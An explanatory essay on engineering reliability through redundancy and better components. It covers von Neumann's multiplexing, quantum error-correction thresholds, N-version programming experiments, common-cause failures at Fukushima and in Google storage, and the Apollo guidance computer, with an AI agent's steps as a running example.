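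Von Neumann warned about two of his assumptions. In a machine with feedback, a signal can return to the organ it came from, which creates strong correlations. The machine may then, he wrote, remember its mistakes and perpetuate them. If each line of a bundle feeds back into itself, the bundle is only a collection of separate loops, each of which loses its stored bit as quickly as the one-bit memory. He suggested a permutation of the lines that should prevent this, but offered it as a plausible guess without a proof. He also called it unrealistic to give every organ the same constant ε. Real failure rates could depend on the inputs, on the organ's history and on the surroundings, and could differ from one organ to the next, but he did not attempt the harder calculation that would account for this.

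### Later limits, and why computers did without them

Mathematicians later established how much of this was true of unreliable gates in general and how much was specific to von Neumann's design. Their sharpest results concern formulas, circuits where each gate's output goes to only one other gate. Bruce Hajek and Timothy Weller proved in 1991 that the limit for formulas of three-input gates is exactly 1/6, so von Neumann's majority organ was already the best possible. William Evans and Nicholas Pippenger showed in 1998 that the limit for NAND formulas is (3 − √7)/4, about 8.9%, which is about eight times the bundle scheme's 1.07%.

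The threshold of a redundancy scheme is the component failure rate above which adding more parts cannot make errors arbitrarily rare. It depends on both the component and the scheme, so a better scheme can work with components that fail too often for a worse one.

In a circuit with m gates, each multiplexed gate may contribute only about 1/m of the permitted failures, so the necessary bundle size grows with the logarithm of m. Following von Neumann, Roland Dobrushin and Sergei Ortyukov showed in the 1970s that multiplying the number of gates by a logarithmic factor is always enough for reliability, and that some functions need this many. Pippenger found in 1985 that a constant factor is enough for almost all functions. These results hold for gates that fail independently and often enough to matter.

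In ordinary computers, gate failures soon became too rare to matter. A chip with a billion gates, a tenth of which switch in each cycle of a one-gigahertz clock, performs about 10²² gate operations a day. Ordinary computers usually run for a day without a logic error, so each gate must fail less than about once in 10²² operations. Von Neumann had considered gates that failed once in 200. Transistors had added about twenty nines to the gate's reliability, and multiplexing it 14,000 times would have been wasteful. Designers still use codes where errors remain common, as in memory, storage and communication, and they still triple the logic in machines exposed to radiation.

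### Quantum computers

Quantum computers are the main current case of machines whose components are too unreliable to use without redundancy. They store information in qubits, which can hold combinations of 0 and 1. Heat, stray fields and imperfect control easily disturb qubits. *Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold* (Google Quantum AI and collaborators, 2024) noted that the best large processors had only recently reached 99.9% reliability for operations on two qubits. Many applications need error rates below 10⁻¹⁰, so these operations were about seven nines short.

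Reading a qubit destroys the combination of 0 and 1 it holds, so a quantum computer cannot correct errors by comparing copies. Physicists instead spread one logical qubit over many physical qubits and measure only checks on small groups, much as Hamming's receiver checks whether the number of ones is even. In the surface code, which Google uses, the data qubits form a square grid, and measuring qubits between them check up to four neighbours each. The machine repeats all the checks every cycle. An ordinary computer, called the decoder, then calculates which errors most probably caused the pattern of failed checks.

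The decoder is reliable hardware, but the measuring qubits fail like the others, so larger codes bring more errors as well as more ability to correct them. The balance depends on the physical error rate p and the threshold p_thr. For a surface code of distance d, meaning that it takes at least (d + 1)/2 physical errors to produce an error in the logical qubit, the logical error rate is roughly

ε_d ∝ (p/p_thr)^((d + 1)/2).

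The code uses 2d² − 1 physical qubits. Each increase of d by two divides the logical error rate by Λ ≈ p_thr/p. If p is above the threshold, Λ is below one, and a larger code performs worse.

Google's team tested surface codes of distance 3, 5 and 7 and measured Λ = 2.14. The distance-7 code used 101 qubits, including four to remove a particular kind of error. Its logical qubit had an error in 0.143% of cycles and held its information 2.4 times as long as the best physical qubit in the code. The team also found direct evidence of a threshold in a working device by injecting extra errors. The advantage of the larger codes shrank as errors were added, and it disappeared when about 20% of the checks detected errors, compared with about 8% in normal operation.

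The experiment tested memory, however, and the distance-7 data was decoded only afterward, as *Real-Time Quantum Error Correction System Stack* (2026) points out. Decoding at full speed is somewhat less accurate. With distance-5 codes, a decoder that kept up with the processor's 1.1-microsecond cycle left an error rate of 0.35%, while a slower neural network left 0.27% on the same data.

### Better qubits and more qubits

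The formula shows how the two routes to reliability combine. Taking logarithms, the number of nines is, apart from a constant,

(d + 1)/2 × log₁₀(p_thr/p).

More qubits raise the first factor and better qubits raise the second, so an improvement in either is worth more when the other is large. Starting from Google's measured error at distance 7 and its Λ of 2.14, the formula gives these logical error rates per cycle:

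| Physical error rate | Distance 7 (97 qubits) | Distance 15 (449 qubits) | Distance 27 (1,457 qubits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| As measured | 1.4 × 10⁻³ | 7 × 10⁻⁵ | 7 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Halved | 9 × 10⁻⁵ | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 4 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Nines gained by halving | 1.2 | 2.4 | 4.2 |

Reaching 4 × 10⁻¹¹ with the existing qubits would take a distance of 53 and about 5,600 qubits. Halving the physical error rate therefore reduces the number of qubits needed by almost three quarters.

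In practice the gain may be smaller. When Google's team varied the error rate in their surface codes, the logical error scaled with an exponent about 80% as large as the formula's, and they suspected that correlated errors were responsible. Their results were closer to the formula with a simpler repetition code, which corrects only one of the two kinds of qubit error. Halving the rate of failed checks in that code cut the logical error at distance 15 by a factor of 250, close to the 256 that the formula predicts.

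The largest suppression comes from a machine with better qubits. In *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold*, Lavasani, Reed and colleagues (2026) used a related family of codes on Helios, a Quantinuum processor whose qubits are trapped ions. At distances 3, 5 and 7, the logical error rates per round of checks were 5.5 × 10⁻⁴, 3.8 × 10⁻⁵ and 5 × 10⁻⁶. Λ was about 12, so each step up in distance added more than one nine, compared with a third of a nine in Google's experiment. The distance-7 code needed only 73 qubits, and its error rate per round was almost 300 times lower than Google's. The exact distance-7 rate is uncertain because it is based on only three failures in 29,000 runs of 20 rounds each. Ion machines are also far slower, taking milliseconds per round.

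One improvement on Helios shows the interaction directly. Ions sometimes leak out of the two states that represent 0 and 1 and then spread errors to other qubits. Lavasani and colleagues used lasers to push leaked ions back during the computation. The same repair to the physical qubits cut the logical error fourfold at distance 3 and eightfold at distance 5. Google saw a similar effect in 2024, when removing leakage from its data qubits lowered the rate of failed checks by only 12% but raised Λ by 35%.

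Other machines also benefit from larger codes now. *Demonstration of Logical Error Suppression in a Surface Code Memory* (2026) found lower logical error rates at larger distances on selected parts of an IBM processor that customers can use over the internet. *Experimental validation of a compact fault-tolerant architecture for trapped ions* (2026) tested a different code on Helios. Increasing the distance from 3 to 6 doubled the number of data qubits from 10 to 20 and cut the error rate 4.5-fold. Discarding a further 0.4% of runs, those with the most doubtful decoding, lowered the rate to about 10⁻⁵, though with a wide margin of error. This combines masking with detection, and it is useful only if the user can rerun the discarded computations.

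Computing with logical qubits is harder than storing them. On Helios, a random logical operation on two qubits failed about 7 times in 10,000 at distance 3 and 7 times in 100,000 at distance 5, so larger codes reduce errors in computation too. Superconducting machines are less advanced. *Surface code logical operations on a superconducting quantum processor* (2026) ran three basic logical operations at distance 3 and simulated larger codes. At the processor's present error rates, the simulations were in the crossover region around the threshold. When the simulated physical error rates were halved, larger codes clearly reduced errors in all three operations.

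Some operations also need a specially prepared "magic state", which they use up. Preparing these states accurately has been one of the most resource-intensive parts of plans for quantum computers. In October 2026, *Bringing the magic* (Rosenfeld and Gidney, 2026) announced that magic state cultivation, a preparation method that needs fewer resources, works on Google's hardware. The method cut error rates roughly 40-fold, according to *Google improves reliability of quantum computers with more efficient technique* (Kitson, 2026).

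### The floor under the logical error rate

Larger codes keep lowering the error rate only while errors stay scattered. Google's researchers look for rare events that damage many qubits together by running long repetition codes, which reach very low error rates with few qubits. In *Suppressing quantum errors by scaling a surface code logical qubit* (2022), a high-energy event, such as a cosmic ray impact, kept the error rate from falling below around 10⁻⁶. When the researchers removed the data from around that event, the error rate fell faster as the code grew.

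Such impacts were hitting the older processors about once every ten seconds. For the 2024 experiments Google changed the design of the qubits' junctions, the thin barriers in each superconducting qubit, so that the debris of an impact could no longer easily cross them. The floor dropped to about 10⁻¹⁰. Between distances 5 and 11, each step in the repetition code now cut errors 8.4-fold. At that rate, going from distance 15 to distance 29 should have made errors about three million times rarer, but beyond distance 15 the improvement slowed and then stopped. Large bursts of errors caused the failures of the longest codes. The team counted six bursts in 5.5 hours of operation and 2 × 10¹⁰ cycles, each affecting about 30 neighbouring qubits for hundreds of cycles.

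The team did not know where the remaining bursts came from. A year later, Kurilovich, Roberts and colleagues traced them to radiation as well in *Correlated Error Bursts in a Gap-Engineered Superconducting Qubit Array* (2025). They monitored 60 qubits for two hours and recorded 101 bursts, presumably including many too mild to make a long code fail. An impact breaks up pairs of electrons in the superconducting metal. The new junctions stop most of the resulting particles from crossing, but particles near the junctions still lower the qubits' frequencies for about a millisecond. A shift of one megahertz is enough to turn a qubit's phase through a full circle in a single cycle, and many qubits shift together. When the researchers ran a repetition code on part of the chip and monitored the qubits beside it, errors in the code coincided with these phase errors in time and place.

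After larger codes stopped helping, Google changed the component and lowered the error floor by four nines. Kurilovich and colleagues also propose changing the component, by building traps into the chip to absorb the energy or the particles before they reach the qubits. For trapped ions, the floor is still unknown. On Helios, failed checks were noticeably correlated only with others in the same or adjacent rounds. This is encouraging, but the distance-7 test lasted only 580,000 rounds, and an event as rare as Google's hourly bursts, which came about once every three billion cycles, would almost certainly not have occurred in that time.

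## Testing whether copies fail independently

Google's longest quantum codes stopped improving because bursts of radiation hit many qubits at once. Identical copies of a program can fail together without any such event because they share the same systematic faults, which a vote among them cannot correct. In the late 1970s Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) proposed a remedy called N-version programming. Separate teams each write a version of the program from the same specification, and a voter passes on the majority output. Chen and Avizienis hoped that programmers who never spoke to each other would rarely make mistakes that caused failures on the same inputs.

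### Why separate work does not give independent failures

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that this hope is misplaced even if the teams share nothing but the specification. Imagine all the programs that teams might write for a given task. For each input x, let θ(x) be the proportion of those programs that fail on it, which is a measure of how difficult the input is. If an engineer picks two programs at random, both fail on x with probability θ(x)², so for any one known input the failures are independent. In use, however, the inputs vary in difficulty, and the probability that both versions fail is the average of θ² over all of them:

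P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

E[θ] is the failure rate of an average version, so the first term is the joint failure rate if versions failed independently. The second term, the variance of difficulty, is never negative and is zero only if every input is equally hard.

Suppose the agent's owner has several versions of each step. Nine steps in ten are easy, and no version fails on them. The rest are hard, and each version fails on them 10% of the time. The average failure rate is still 1%, but two versions both fail with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, ten times the 0.0001 expected under independence. The identity gives the same answer, since 0.01² + 0.0009 = 0.001. If one version has failed, the step must be hard, so another version's chance of failing rises from 1% to 10%. A three-way vote now fails on 0.28% of steps instead of 0.03%, and the 100-step job succeeds 75.5% of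 the time instead of 97.1%.

Eckhardt and Lee worked through a case with much better components. Their hypothetical versions fail on two inputs in 10,000 on average, and no input causes more than 10% of them to fail. Voting among five versions cuts failures about a hundredfold, but the independence formula predicts more than 100,000-fold. Getting below one failure in a billion takes 17 versions, rather than the five that would be enough if failures were independent. The numbers are illustrative, because Eckhardt and Lee had no data on how difficulty varies in real software.

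Condorcet's theorem applies to each input separately, so a very large vote fails on the inputs that most versions get wrong. As the number of versions grows, the failure rate approaches the share of inputs with θ above one half, plus half the share with θ exactly one half. In the agent example, no more than 10% of versions fail on any step, so a large enough vote would remove nearly all failures. Suppose instead that one step in 60 causes 60% of versions to fail and the other steps cause no failures. A single version still fails 1% of the time on average, but a large vote fails 1.7% of the time.

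All this describes averages over randomly chosen versions. A particular pair may fail on entirely different inputs, and designers who deliberately make versions different are trying to produce such pairs.

### A floor that more votes cannot lower

Copies can also fail together from a common cause, such as a wrong document that every copy reads. The common-shock model is the simplest description of this. With probability r, all the copies share a single outcome, which is wrong with probability p. Otherwise they fail independently. If V_N(p) is the failure probability of a vote among N independent copies, then

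P(vote fails) = r p + (1 − r) V_N(p).

When p is below one half, V_N(p) shrinks towards zero as the owner adds copies, leaving a shared-failure floor of r p. This floor is r times the failure rate of a single copy, so voting can add at most −log₁₀ r nines, or one nine when r = 0.1. The agent's steps need two more nines, so r has to be about 1% or less.

With r = 0.1 and p = 0.01, five copies fail about once in 1,000 steps, and the job succeeds 90.4% of the time instead of 99.9%. Adding more copies would raise the success rate by at most about 0.1 percentage points.

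In this model, the correlation between the failures of any two copies is exactly r. Measuring this correlation is not enough to determine the floor in general, because systems with the same correlation can have very different floors. In the example with hard and easy steps, the correlation is 0.09, almost the same as here, but there is no floor.

| Copies per step | Job success if independent | Hard and easy steps (correlation 0.09) | Common shock (correlation 0.10) |
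|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36.6% | 36.6% | 36.6% |
| 3 | 97.1% | 75.5% | 88.1% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 91.8% | 90.4% |
| 9 | 99.9999% | 99.1% | 90.5% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 100% | 90.5% |

The hard and easy steps do more damage than the common shock with three copies, but much less with nine, and the job then meets its target. The correlation depends on how often two copies fail together, while a vote among nine depends on how often five do. Eckhardt and Lee likewise doubted that a single correlation coefficient could describe how versions fail together.

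The same problem limits a popular summary figure, the effective number of votes. If N copies have pairwise correlation r, the average of their votes varies as much as the average of

N / (1 + (N − 1) r)

independent votes. With r = 0.1, five copies count as 3.6 votes, 100 copies count as 9.2, and no number of copies counts as more than ten. This is a fair guide to how precisely a group of correlated judges can estimate an average. It is a poor guide to rare failures. Nine independent copies of the agent's step would fail about once in 80 million votes, whereas under the common shock even a million copies fail once in 1,000.

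### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

The best-known test of independence in software comes from Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, each write a program from the same specification. The program had to decide from simulated radar readings whether to launch an interceptor missile. Before starting, Knight and Leveson corrected ambiguities in the specification that an earlier experiment had exposed. They told the students not to discuss the work with one another, and accepted only programs that passed 200 random tests. Each program got a different set of tests so that the screening would not filter out common faults.

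They then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared the 241 values each program produced for each input with those of a carefully tested reference program. Any difference counted as a failure. Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests, and the worst was right on 99.03%. The average failure rate was about 0.07%.

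At these rates, if the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 126 of the million tests. They did so on 1,255, ten times as many. Three or more were expected to fail together less than once, but did so 704 times, and eight programs failed together on two of the tests. The count of 1,255 was 100 standard deviations above the prediction, so Knight and Leveson rejected independence.

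The common faults they had analysed involved programs from both universities, so similar backgrounds at one university did not explain the result. They traced some of the failures to particular errors of reasoning. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic but can differ when a computer rounds the numbers. Others, when checking whether three points lay on a straight line, tested whether the angle at one point was zero and forgot that an angle of 180 degrees also makes a line. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did.

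The cosine mistake, by contrast, made each of the four programs fail between 71 and 206 times, but it made two or more fail on the same test only eight times. Programs that share a mistake therefore do not always fail together. Knight and Leveson also reported later that many joint failures came from faults that looked unrelated and were in different parts of the programs.

Voting still helped. The average group of three programs failed on about 0.004% of the tests, compared with 0.07% for a single program. If the programs had failed independently, the figure would have been about 0.0001%, so voting added a little over one nine instead of nearly three. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) caution in *Modelling software design diversity* that, despite these averages, some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

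### The critics and the later experiments

Avizienis and several of his former students argued that a rigorous version of N-version programming would have eliminated most of the faults before acceptance. They objected that the programmers were students working alone on a class project, that nobody had imposed a development method, that the six-page specification described a very small program, and that 200 acceptance tests were too few.

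Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their programs failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. The 200 tests were only a screen for programs the students had already tested themselves. Later work by Timothy Shimeall and Leveson suggested that even extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults behind joint failures. Their programs averaged about 550 lines and the UCLA critics' Pascal program had about 1,300, but both were small compared with a medium-sized program in industry, which has at least 50,000. Knight and Leveson agreed that professionals would have been better subjects, but saw no reason to expect fewer joint failures from them. One participant with more than ten years of professional experience had made errors that led to joint failures with the program of a student who had no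 professional experience.

The critics also pointed out that their own experiment had found few identical faults. Knight and Leveson replied that nobody had tested those programs for independence, which requires counting joint failures instead of identical faults. They added that the UCLA specification was 64 pages long because it prescribed algorithms, which left the versions less room to differ.

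Another objection was that Knight and Leveson counted a vote as failed whenever most versions were wrong, even if the wrong answers differed and the voter could have detected the disagreement. They argued that a system has also failed if it produces no answer when it needs one. That is right for an aircraft's flight controls, but less convincing for an agent that can stop and ask a person, because the disagreement then causes only a delay.

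Bishop (1995) suggested in *Review of Software Design Diversity* that the missile program may have been close to a worst case for joint failures. The program combines many conditions with a logical OR, which is true if any one of them is true, so an error in one condition has no effect on the output while another condition is true. The inputs that reveal an error in one version therefore tend to reveal unrelated errors in the others. Bishop estimated that this effect could multiply joint failures by ten or a hundred.

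Independence did not hold on more favourable tasks either. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* describes a NASA-led follow-up in which sixty programmers from four universities produced twenty versions of an aerospace program. Errors had little opportunity to mask each other in this task. According to Bishop, the average group of three versions failed only four times less often than a single version, because several teams had misunderstood the specification or the problem in nearly the same way. An experiment by the University of Iowa and Rockwell, with closer control of the specification and much more testing, achieved a thirteenfold improvement. Better development methods seem to reduce shared failures, as the UCLA group claimed, but no experiment has shown that they make failures independent.

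Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's test with coding agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They gave the original specification to agents built on 23 language models and ran the 48 programs that passed the screening on a million inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent. Voting among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131.

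### Common causes in nuclear plants

Engineers who assess the risk of nuclear plants cannot run a million tests on emergency generators, so they estimate shared failures from operating records. The simplest method is the beta-factor model. It divides a component's failure probability Q into a fraction β that comes from common causes and a remainder that is independent. As PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, a guide for users of reliability software, explains, the model assumes that a common cause disables every component in the group. If a plant has N generators and needs only one, then

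P(all fail) ≈ βQ + ((1 − β)Q)^N.

Here β plays the same role as r in the common-shock model. Analysts often use 0.1 as a first estimate, and a lower value if the records or a design review justify it. Suppose each generator fails to start 1% of the time and β is 0.1. Two generators then both fail 0.11% of the time, instead of the 0.01% expected if they failed independently. Adding a third generator lowers the chance that all of them fail only to 0.10%.

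The model exaggerates the damage from causes that disable only two of four generators. More detailed models have separate parameters for causes that disable two, three or all of the components, but they need more data on events that are rare. The analyst also has to decide which components belong in a group. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describes a group as components that usually resemble each other in purpose, manufacturer, maintenance or environment.

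Backup power equipment at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan failed together mainly because it shared an environment. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut off the plant's outside power. The emergency diesel generators started automatically and kept the cooling systems running, according to TEPCO's *Accident Review*, the operator's own account. About 40 minutes later a tsunami began arriving. It flooded generators and the panels that distributed their power, and five of the six reactor units lost all AC power within minutes. One generator at Unit 6 kept running, and operators shared its output with Unit 5. Years of routine starting tests could have measured how often these generators failed to start, but not how they would fare in a flood.

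### Failure bursts in Google's storage

Computer companies have far more failures to learn from. *Availability in Globally Distributed Storage Systems* (Ford, Labelle and colleagues, 2010) analyses a year of records from tens of Google storage clusters, each with 1,000 to 7,000 machines. It concentrates on outages of at least 15 minutes and groups failures into bursts, in which each failure starts within two minutes of the one before.

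"Availability in Globally Distributed Storage Systems" reports that 37% of machine failures belonged to a burst of at least two machines. If failures were unrelated, only about 8% would fall in a burst by chance. Some bursts were sudden, as when a data centre lost power. Others came from maintenance, such as an upgrade that restarted machines one after another. Many bursts were concentrated in racks, whose machines can share a network switch and a power supply. Only 3% of the bursts that affected ten or more machines involved machines that were all in different racks.

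Google keeps several copies of each piece of data on different machines, and one working copy is enough to read it. Ford and colleagues calculated the average time until no copy of a given piece is available, first with the bursts they had observed and then as if machines failed just as often but independently:

| Copies | Days, with bursts | Days, if independent | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
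| 2 | 150,000 | 500,000 | 3 times |
| 3 | 6.8 million | 1.4 billion | 200 times |
| 4 | 140 million | 2.8 trillion | 20,000 times |
| 5 | 2.4 billion | 9,000 trillion | 3.7 million times |

Both columns come from a model, but its errors are small by comparison. For the two clusters with both predicted and measured times reported, the model's predictions with bursts were within about a factor of five of the measurements.

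Assuming that copies fail independently causes little error with two copies but a very large error with five. Extra copies are still worthwhile, because a fourth makes this temporary kind of data loss about 20 times rarer and a fifth makes it another 17 times rarer. Each adds more than one nine, whereas each would add more than three if failures were independent. The common-shock model would have predicted almost no gain. It fits poorly because most bursts affect only a small part of a cluster, and Google's software also puts the copies in different racks.

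Ignoring the bursts of failures would also have led the engineers to choose the wrong fix. For one error-correcting code in the study, rebuilding lost data 10% faster would cut unavailability by 19% if machines failed independently. With the bursts included, even rebuilding it 90% faster would cut unavailability by only 6%.

### Running the test

The agent's owner can test for independence by giving every copy the same steps from real jobs and recording which copies get each one right. The owner needs a way to judge the answers other than the vote, because copies that all make the same mistake still agree. Knight and Leveson noted that two earlier experiments had accepted an output as correct whenever both versions produced it, so the experiments could have missed shared mistakes, which are the failures that matter most.

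If copies i and j fail on F_i and F_j of T steps, independence predicts F_i F_j / T joint failures. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, compare this number with the observed count O by computing

z = (O − F_i F_j / T) / √(F_i F_j (T − F_i)(T − F_j) / (T²(T − 1))).

A z near zero is consistent with independence, and a large positive z means the copies fail together more often than independent copies would. For example, if two copies each fail on 100 of 10,000 steps, independence predicts one joint failure. An r of 0.1 would produce about eleven, giving a z of about 10.

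A short log can easily miss a dependence that matters. To meet the agent's target, r can be at most about 1%. At that level, the owner should expect two joint failures in 10,000 steps, compared with one if the copies fail independently, and that difference is too small to detect. In a million steps the expected numbers are 199 and 100, which are easy to tell apart. A log of 10,000 steps with no joint failures is still compatible with a true rate of up to about three in 10,000, at 95% confidence, while the owner can tolerate only one failed vote in 10,000.

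Bishop's dependency factor, D, is the ratio of observed joint failures to the number predicted under independence. It can fall below one. In a study of reactor-protection software, some pairs of faults never caused a joint failure because one program could err only by outputting 1 and the other only by outputting 0. When D is above one, the correlation between two equally reliable copies with failure rate p is about (D − 1)p, so a tenfold excess is more serious at a failure rate of 1% than at 0.01%. Pairs do not determine the floor, so the owner should also count the steps on which a majority of the copies failed.

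The owner then repeats the comparison within classes of difficulty, sorting the steps by something known beforehand, such as the length of the input or the tool involved. Sorting them by how many copies failed would predetermine the result. Nogueira and colleagues separate ordinary tests from edge cases for this reason. In the example with hard and easy steps, each copy fails on 10% of the hard steps and two copies fail together on 1% of them, as independence predicts. Difficulty then explains the whole excess, and work on the hard steps is likely to help. If an excess remains within each class, either the classes are too broad or the copies share some other cause of failure. In both cases, the overall rate of joint failures determines whether the job succeeds. Nogueira and colleagues found that voting among programs written by language models delivered less than half the gain expected under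 independence.

Finally, the owner should list what the copies have in common, including inputs, specifications, power, suppliers and the people who maintain them. For model calls, the list might include the prompt, the retrieved documents, the tools and the model itself. The Google study shows a way to test whether an item on the list is linked to joint failures. For each burst of failures, Ford and colleagues counted the pairs of failed machines that shared a rack and compared that count with the number expected if failures were random. The same method works for failed steps that used the same document or tool.

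Some items on the list will not have caused any failures in the log, just as the low ground at Fukushima had caused none before 2011. The owner can test some of these directly, for example by putting an error into a document that all five copies read and counting how many repeat it.

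## Improving the component itself

Rewriting an unclear instruction corrects every copy of an agent's step, so it lowers both the failure rate of each copy and the floor set by failures that all copies share. Engineers' fairly standard routine for repairs like this is to record every failure, find and remove its cause, screen out weak parts, run the rest below their limits, use few kinds of part, and check that each fix worked.

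### Finding and removing faults

The computer that guided the Apollo spacecraft to the Moon is a well-documented example. *MIT's Role in Project Apollo* (Hall, 1972) describes how the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and its contractors made the computer reliable. Jack Poundstone, who worked on it, recalls in the Apollo Guidance Computer History Project's *AGC Conference 3* (2001) that the policy was to "analyze every stinking failure down to the nitty-gritty."

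One of the faults they found was a design error. The designers had left some logic gates without power to give other gates extra inputs, not knowing that an unpowered gate could slow the signal. The fault stayed hidden until late in production, when the supplier's transistors began to have a higher average gain. Three computers built from the same batch would all have had slow signals, so a vote among them would have been little help. When a similar problem appeared in the next version of the computer, engineers grounded the unused inputs and ordered a modified gate for those positions, which removed the fault from every machine.

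Screening deals with parts that are weak from manufacture. Every gate went through temperature cycles, a centrifuge, leak tests and a period of operation, with electrical tests in between. Engineers then judged the whole lot by what had failed and why. A lot of 5,000 gates was unacceptable if the main electrical tests found more than one break caused by corrosion, scratches or similar damage to the wiring on the chip. About a fifth of the best supplier's lots did not meet the limits. Hall reports that such lots did cause failures when used in computers.

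Running parts below their limits protects against weaknesses that screening misses. Some transistors were poorly attached to their cases and could not shed heat well. Testing every transistor for this flaw would have been difficult and expensive, but the computer ran cool enough for the flawed ones to survive.

The MIT team also allowed very few kinds of part, although the circuit designers complained constantly. The first version of the computer used a single type of logic gate, and the second used two that differed only in their wiring. With so few types, engineers could study each one closely, and the large orders gave suppliers a reason to meet the requirements. A power transistor that appeared only once in each computer took as much analysis as parts that appeared hundreds of times.

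Fixes must be checked because they can fail or cause new faults. When some chips came loose from their packages, the supplier began scrubbing them harder into place. This piled up gold around the chips, and crumbs of it broke off and caused short circuits. Loose particles of various origins accounted for 58 failures, most of them in acceptance tests. In another case, a supplier fixed an unstable diode by adding its own test, then dropped the test in a later production run because no document required it. The fault came back, and MIT's screening caught it again.

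### Why each nine takes about ten times the exposure

Tests reveal a fault only when it causes a failure, so rare faults take longer to find. Suppose one fault spoils a share q of all steps. It stays hidden through T test steps with probability of about e^(−qT). If engineers remove every fault that shows itself, this one adds on average

q e^(−qT) ≤ 1/(eT) ≈ 0.37/T

to the failure rate that remains. The worst case is q = 1/T, because more frequent faults rarely stay hidden and rarer ones do less harm. A component that starts with k faults therefore ends up with an expected failure rate of at most 0.37k/T. If the agent's step has 30 faults, 1,000 test steps bring the limit down to 1.1%, 10,000 steps to 0.11% and 100,000 steps to 0.011%. To be sure of four nines on average, the owner needs about 110,000 steps, or 1,100 runs of the 100-step job.

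Progress is faster if most of the faults are frequent. It is slower if people overlook failures, or if repairs don't work or introduce new faults.

A test on a small sample can easily miss a fault that matters later. One memory module for the Apollo computer passed a stress test before production began, but thin copper wires then broke in several production modules during vibration tests. The wires had a low and roughly constant chance of breaking, so testing a single module was unlikely to reveal the problem. Tests on about 100 gates from each manufacturer could likewise find only fairly common kinds of failure.

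Using one type of gate helped here too, because each hour that a computer ran added thousands of hours of experience with the same part. By June 1966 the computer's microcircuits had run for a total of 221 million part-hours in working systems and were failing 0.03 times per million hours (Hall, 1966). A single circuit would have to run for about 25,000 years to match that total. An agent's owner can do the same by building many jobs from a few standard steps.

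### Two computers of the Apollo programme

In 1963 NASA considered replacing MIT's computer with one that IBM was developing for the Saturn V, the rocket that launched the spacecraft. The main issue was reliability, which NASA (1963) compared for the two designs. MIT's had a single channel and a predicted mean time between failures of 1,476 hours. If it ran continuously for the 190 hours of a lunar mission, it had about an 88% chance of avoiding a failure, short of the 99.87% goal. The plan then was for the astronauts to carry a spare for each of its three trays of parts and swap them in when something failed.

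IBM's computer used triple modular redundancy. Each of its three channels was about as reliable as the MIT machine, and its logic was divided into seven modules per channel, with voters at their outputs. The memory and the power supplies were duplicated. If the whole machine had consisted of seven equal triplicated modules with perfect voters, its chance of failing in 190 hours would have been about

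3 × (190/1,476)² / 7 = 0.7%.

Voting would thus have added about 1.2 nines with parts of the same quality. It tripled power consumption, from 100 watts to 300. With its spare trays, the MIT computer would have been about as heavy and large as IBM's.

NASA was still discussing whether to replace MIT's computer in May 1964, according to a note in *Computers in Spaceflight*, but the spacecraft kept it. Hall writes that his group studied several forms of redundancy and found none that met the limits on power, size and weight. He adds that doing without redundancy gave everyone a reason to improve the parts.

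The rocket used the voting computer. In a 1967 abstract reproduced by the NASA Office of Logic Design, F. B. Moore and J. B. White of NASA explain that the guidance and control system was too complex for a single-channel design to be reliable enough. Voting also suits a rocket because the computer keeps running without a pause when a part fails. Tracing a fault in the MIT computer to a single module by trying spares could take up to an hour and a half, and the launch and the burn towards the Moon together took only about three and a half hours.

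The Apollo computer that flew contained about 10,000 electronic parts, not counting its magnetic memory cores and connectors. They included 2,826 integrated circuits, all but 32 of them logic gates. An early estimate put the computer's mean time between failures at about 3,000 hours. By the end of 1971, Hall counted five failures, all on the ground, among 42 computers. Four were in logic gates and one was in a transformer.

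The size of this improvement depends on which hours are counted. The 42 computers had existed for a total of 876,000 hours since NASA accepted them, which gives 175,000 hours per failure. They were switched off for most of that time, but Hall argued that it should still count because running the computers did not make faults like these five more likely. After allowing for the vibration and temperature changes of a mission, he got 50,000 hours per failure, 17 times the early estimate. Counting only the roughly 44,000 hours when the computers were switched on gives about 8,700 hours per failure, three times the early estimate.

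Hall's count also leaves out ten failures from loose particles, which appeared only when engineers shook returned computers much harder than a flight would. On his figures, the command module's computer had a 99.6% chance of lasting the mission and the lunar module's had a 99.8% chance, compared with an original requirement of 99.8%. Because he counted only five failures, the true failure rate could easily be half or twice his estimate.

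The Apollo computer did have some redundancy. The MIT team improved its parts to deal with permanent faults, and used detection and repetition for transient ones, such as a bit that flips because of electrical noise. NASA's comparison put transient faults at five to ten times as common as permanent ones. IBM's voters corrected them automatically, while MIT's computer detected many of them and restarted its programs. Seconds after launch, lightning struck Apollo 12 and disturbed its power supply, but the computer restarted successfully. Hall says the restarts may have saved some missions.

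### Airliners with two engines

Better engines allowed airlines to fly ocean routes with fewer engines per aircraft. For decades, American rules required two-engine airliners to stay within 60 minutes of a suitable airport, measured at single-engine speed, so airlines mostly used aircraft with three or four engines to cross oceans. According to Chiles (2007), the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) made its first exception in 1977, when it allowed 75 minutes in the Caribbean. It later extended the limit in stages as engines became more reliable.

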